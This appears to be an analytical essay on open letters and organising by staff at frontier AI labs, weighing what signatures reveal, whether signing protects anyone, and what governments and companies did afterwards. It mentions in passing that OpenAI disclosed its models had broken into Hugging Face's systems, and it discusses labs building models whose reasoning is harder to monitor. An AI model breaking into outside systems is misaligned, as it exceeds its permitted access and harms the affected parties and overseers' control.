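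The differences between labs in July match how warmly management received the letter. In June, Anthropic had called for the option of a slowdown, and its chief executive signed the letter. OpenAI endorsed it more cautiously, and Google made a neutral statement. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

This pattern could arise because people sign more readily when their bosses approve. It could also arise because Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI, some of whom now run the company. The organisers may also have had more friends there. Comparing staff who signed before and after learning that their executives had signed would help separate these explanations, but the public list doesn't include dates.

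### What a signature is evidence of

A signature is strong evidence of a belief if people without the belief would rarely sign. In an invented lab of 1,000 people, 300 think catastrophe is likely. A mild letter that management approves of is signed by 60 of the 300 worried staff and 70 of the 700 others. A second letter demands an immediate halt, and only nine worried people and one other person sign it.

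| | Signers | Worried, among signers | Worried, among those who didn't sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, approved letter | 130 | 46% | 28% |
| Demand for a halt | 10 | 90% | 29% |

The mild letter has 13 times as many signers as the demand for a halt, but fewer than half of them are worried. Signing the demand is much stronger evidence that a person is worried. For both letters, the people who didn't sign are almost as worried as the staff as a whole, so a missing signature is weak evidence of what someone thinks. Those people may disagree with the letter, be afraid to sign or dislike petitions, and many may never have opened the email.

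In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. Six current Anthropic employees signed, along with four from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind, none of them in leadership, according to the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Nine months later, *Pacing the Frontier* had 73 times as many signatories from these three labs by its first evening.

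Fear alone doesn't explain the difference. Many staff presumably oppose a ban, and a researcher who signed a call for one while working towards superintelligence would have to explain why she hadn't quit. The institute is also an outside campaign group, and its statement may never have reached most staff. Opinion had probably changed by July too, because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The comparison does show that few staff may sign a strong demand even when concern is widespread. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, signed the 2025 statement, so leading a lab didn't rule out supporting a ban.

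Staff will sign petitions against management's wishes in large numbers on some subjects. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition in spring 2026 against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI. *Pacing the Frontier* drew fewer signatures from nearly a dozen companies combined. The Meta programme affected the signers directly, and American law gives its clearest protection to joint complaints about working conditions. So fear of the employer alone can't explain why so few people sign letters about catastrophe. Many may find the subject less pressing than their own privacy.

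Pressure to sign is a smaller worry for *Pacing the Frontier* than for the OpenAI letter of 2023. About 90% of Anthropic's staff hadn't signed on the first evening, so someone who held back didn't stand out. Pressure could still have been strong in a small safety team where the head and most members had signed. A junior employee might also have signed because she saw the chief executive's name and thought signing would do her no harm.

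Signatures became less informative as letters multiplied, because one more signature from someone who signs everything reveals little. The Irish Times reports that by September some lab staff were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

Personal comments are more useful than signatures because the writer has to choose what to say. When the list had 1,171 signers, about 6% of them (76) had left a comment on its website. The comments differ a great deal, though each signer counts equally in the total. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depended on slowing the race. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about governance, safety and the public interest without mentioning extinction. The 76 commenters are unlikely to be typical of all signers, since people with strong feelings are more likely to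 comment.

*Pacing the Frontier* is good evidence that many senior researchers want governments to prepare for a slowdown. It is poor evidence of how many staff want one now, and it provides almost no evidence of whether they are afraid to say so, because an employer that helped write a letter is unlikely to punish people for signing it.

### Whether signing protected anyone

There is no clear case of signing a letter protecting someone from punishment, and such a case would be hard to identify, because a company that leaves a signer alone may have been deterred by the number of names or may never have intended to punish them.

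Even if OpenAI punished none of its 394 signers, that would be almost no guide to what it would do about a letter it disliked. OpenAI made one decision, to support the letter, and it covered all 394 people, so the result is closer to one observation than to 394. Under a common statistical rule, if something happens in none of n cases, the true risk is probably below 3/n, which here would be about 0.8%. But that rule requires independent cases, and these aren't.

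*We Will Not Be Divided* is a better test because signers were asking their companies to turn down a powerful customer. Neither company is reported to have fired anyone for signing. But half of the early signers hid their names, and outsiders would find it hard to see quieter punishments such as a missed promotion. Kalinowski and Turner chose to leave over the military deals.

OpenAI dismissed Wang about two months after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. The company said she had mishandled sensitive information, and nothing public links her dismissal to the letter. Joint signing wouldn't have protected her from that accusation, because it was about her own conduct.

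### What governments and companies did next

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the US government, so the government's response matters more than the companies' praise. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord with four voluntary commitments: internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments and a board committee to receive the results. None of these sets a pace for development. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says they don't go much further than what the companies had already promised.

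In the accord, the companies also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. That could be more important, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The Center for AI Safety suggests the promise of regular meetings might work as the legal waiver Amodei had asked for, though no court appears to have tested this.

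Some signers have since gone further than the letter. Pachocki wrote in September that companies should coordinate to slow down "as needed", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until there were shared safety standards, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). OpenAI also said it had slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training. The letter may have made such statements easier, but the break-in at Hugging Face, which came first, is at least as good an explanation.

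### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Irish Times describes it as an informal project that aims to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin addressed people who were wondering whether to follow Coxon and encouraged those who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage.

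The coalition doesn't appear to have published a pledge, the number of its members or the companies they work for. Secrecy makes sense for a group whose members could lose their jobs, but it means outsiders can't tell how large the group is or what its members have agreed to do. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* reports that the coalition already supports interested employees and is studying other ways to organise.

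Astral Codex Ten argues that staff wouldn't need a recognised union to benefit from labour law, because many safety issues are also workplace issues, such as the size of safety teams and the treatment of whistleblowers. AI that automates research would threaten researchers' jobs, which might interest colleagues who don't worry about extinction. Astral Codex Ten also argues that a company would hesitate to fire a few dozen good AI researchers, even for a strike that the law didn't protect, because they are so hard to replace.

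That is probably true of a few dozen leading researchers, but it is less reassuring for a junior engineer or someone on a work visa. OpenAI dismissed three specialists in October despite the bad publicity, which suggests scarce skills don't always protect people, at least when the company can cite a breach of its rules.

The essay also claims that workers could help companies stop racing each other. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because they expect Anthropic to build one otherwise. Organised staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would refuse to work on such a model. If both groups refused, neither company would have to fear that the other would build it. Unions face less antitrust scrutiny than companies do when they coordinate, so staff might be able to make a deal that their executives can't. They would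 have to be careful about management's part in it, though, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1945 that a union loses its antitrust exemption when it joins with employers to restrain competition.

### No known stoppage

No pledge by frontier lab staff to stop work appears to have taken effect. The OpenAI letter of 2023 came closest, but the staff were threatening to move to Microsoft and keep building AI there, and the board gave way before anyone had to leave. The sealed pledge proposed in May 2026 seems to have remained a proposal. Some DeepMind staff in London have considered "research strikes" over military work, which would test more directly whether staff will stop work. OpenAI has paused training, but management made those decisions after security failures.

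So there is no evidence yet on how many people would keep such a promise. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* didn't offer to give up any work or pay. The signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* hadn't threatened to leave, and most apparently stayed in their jobs after their companies did what they had opposed. Executives have seen two large letters from staff and have not yet had to replace a team because of either.

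A refusal to build one design would be easier to organise than a general stoppage. It might need only the few dozen people at each lab who have the necessary skills, and they could continue their other work. But the company could easily identify them.
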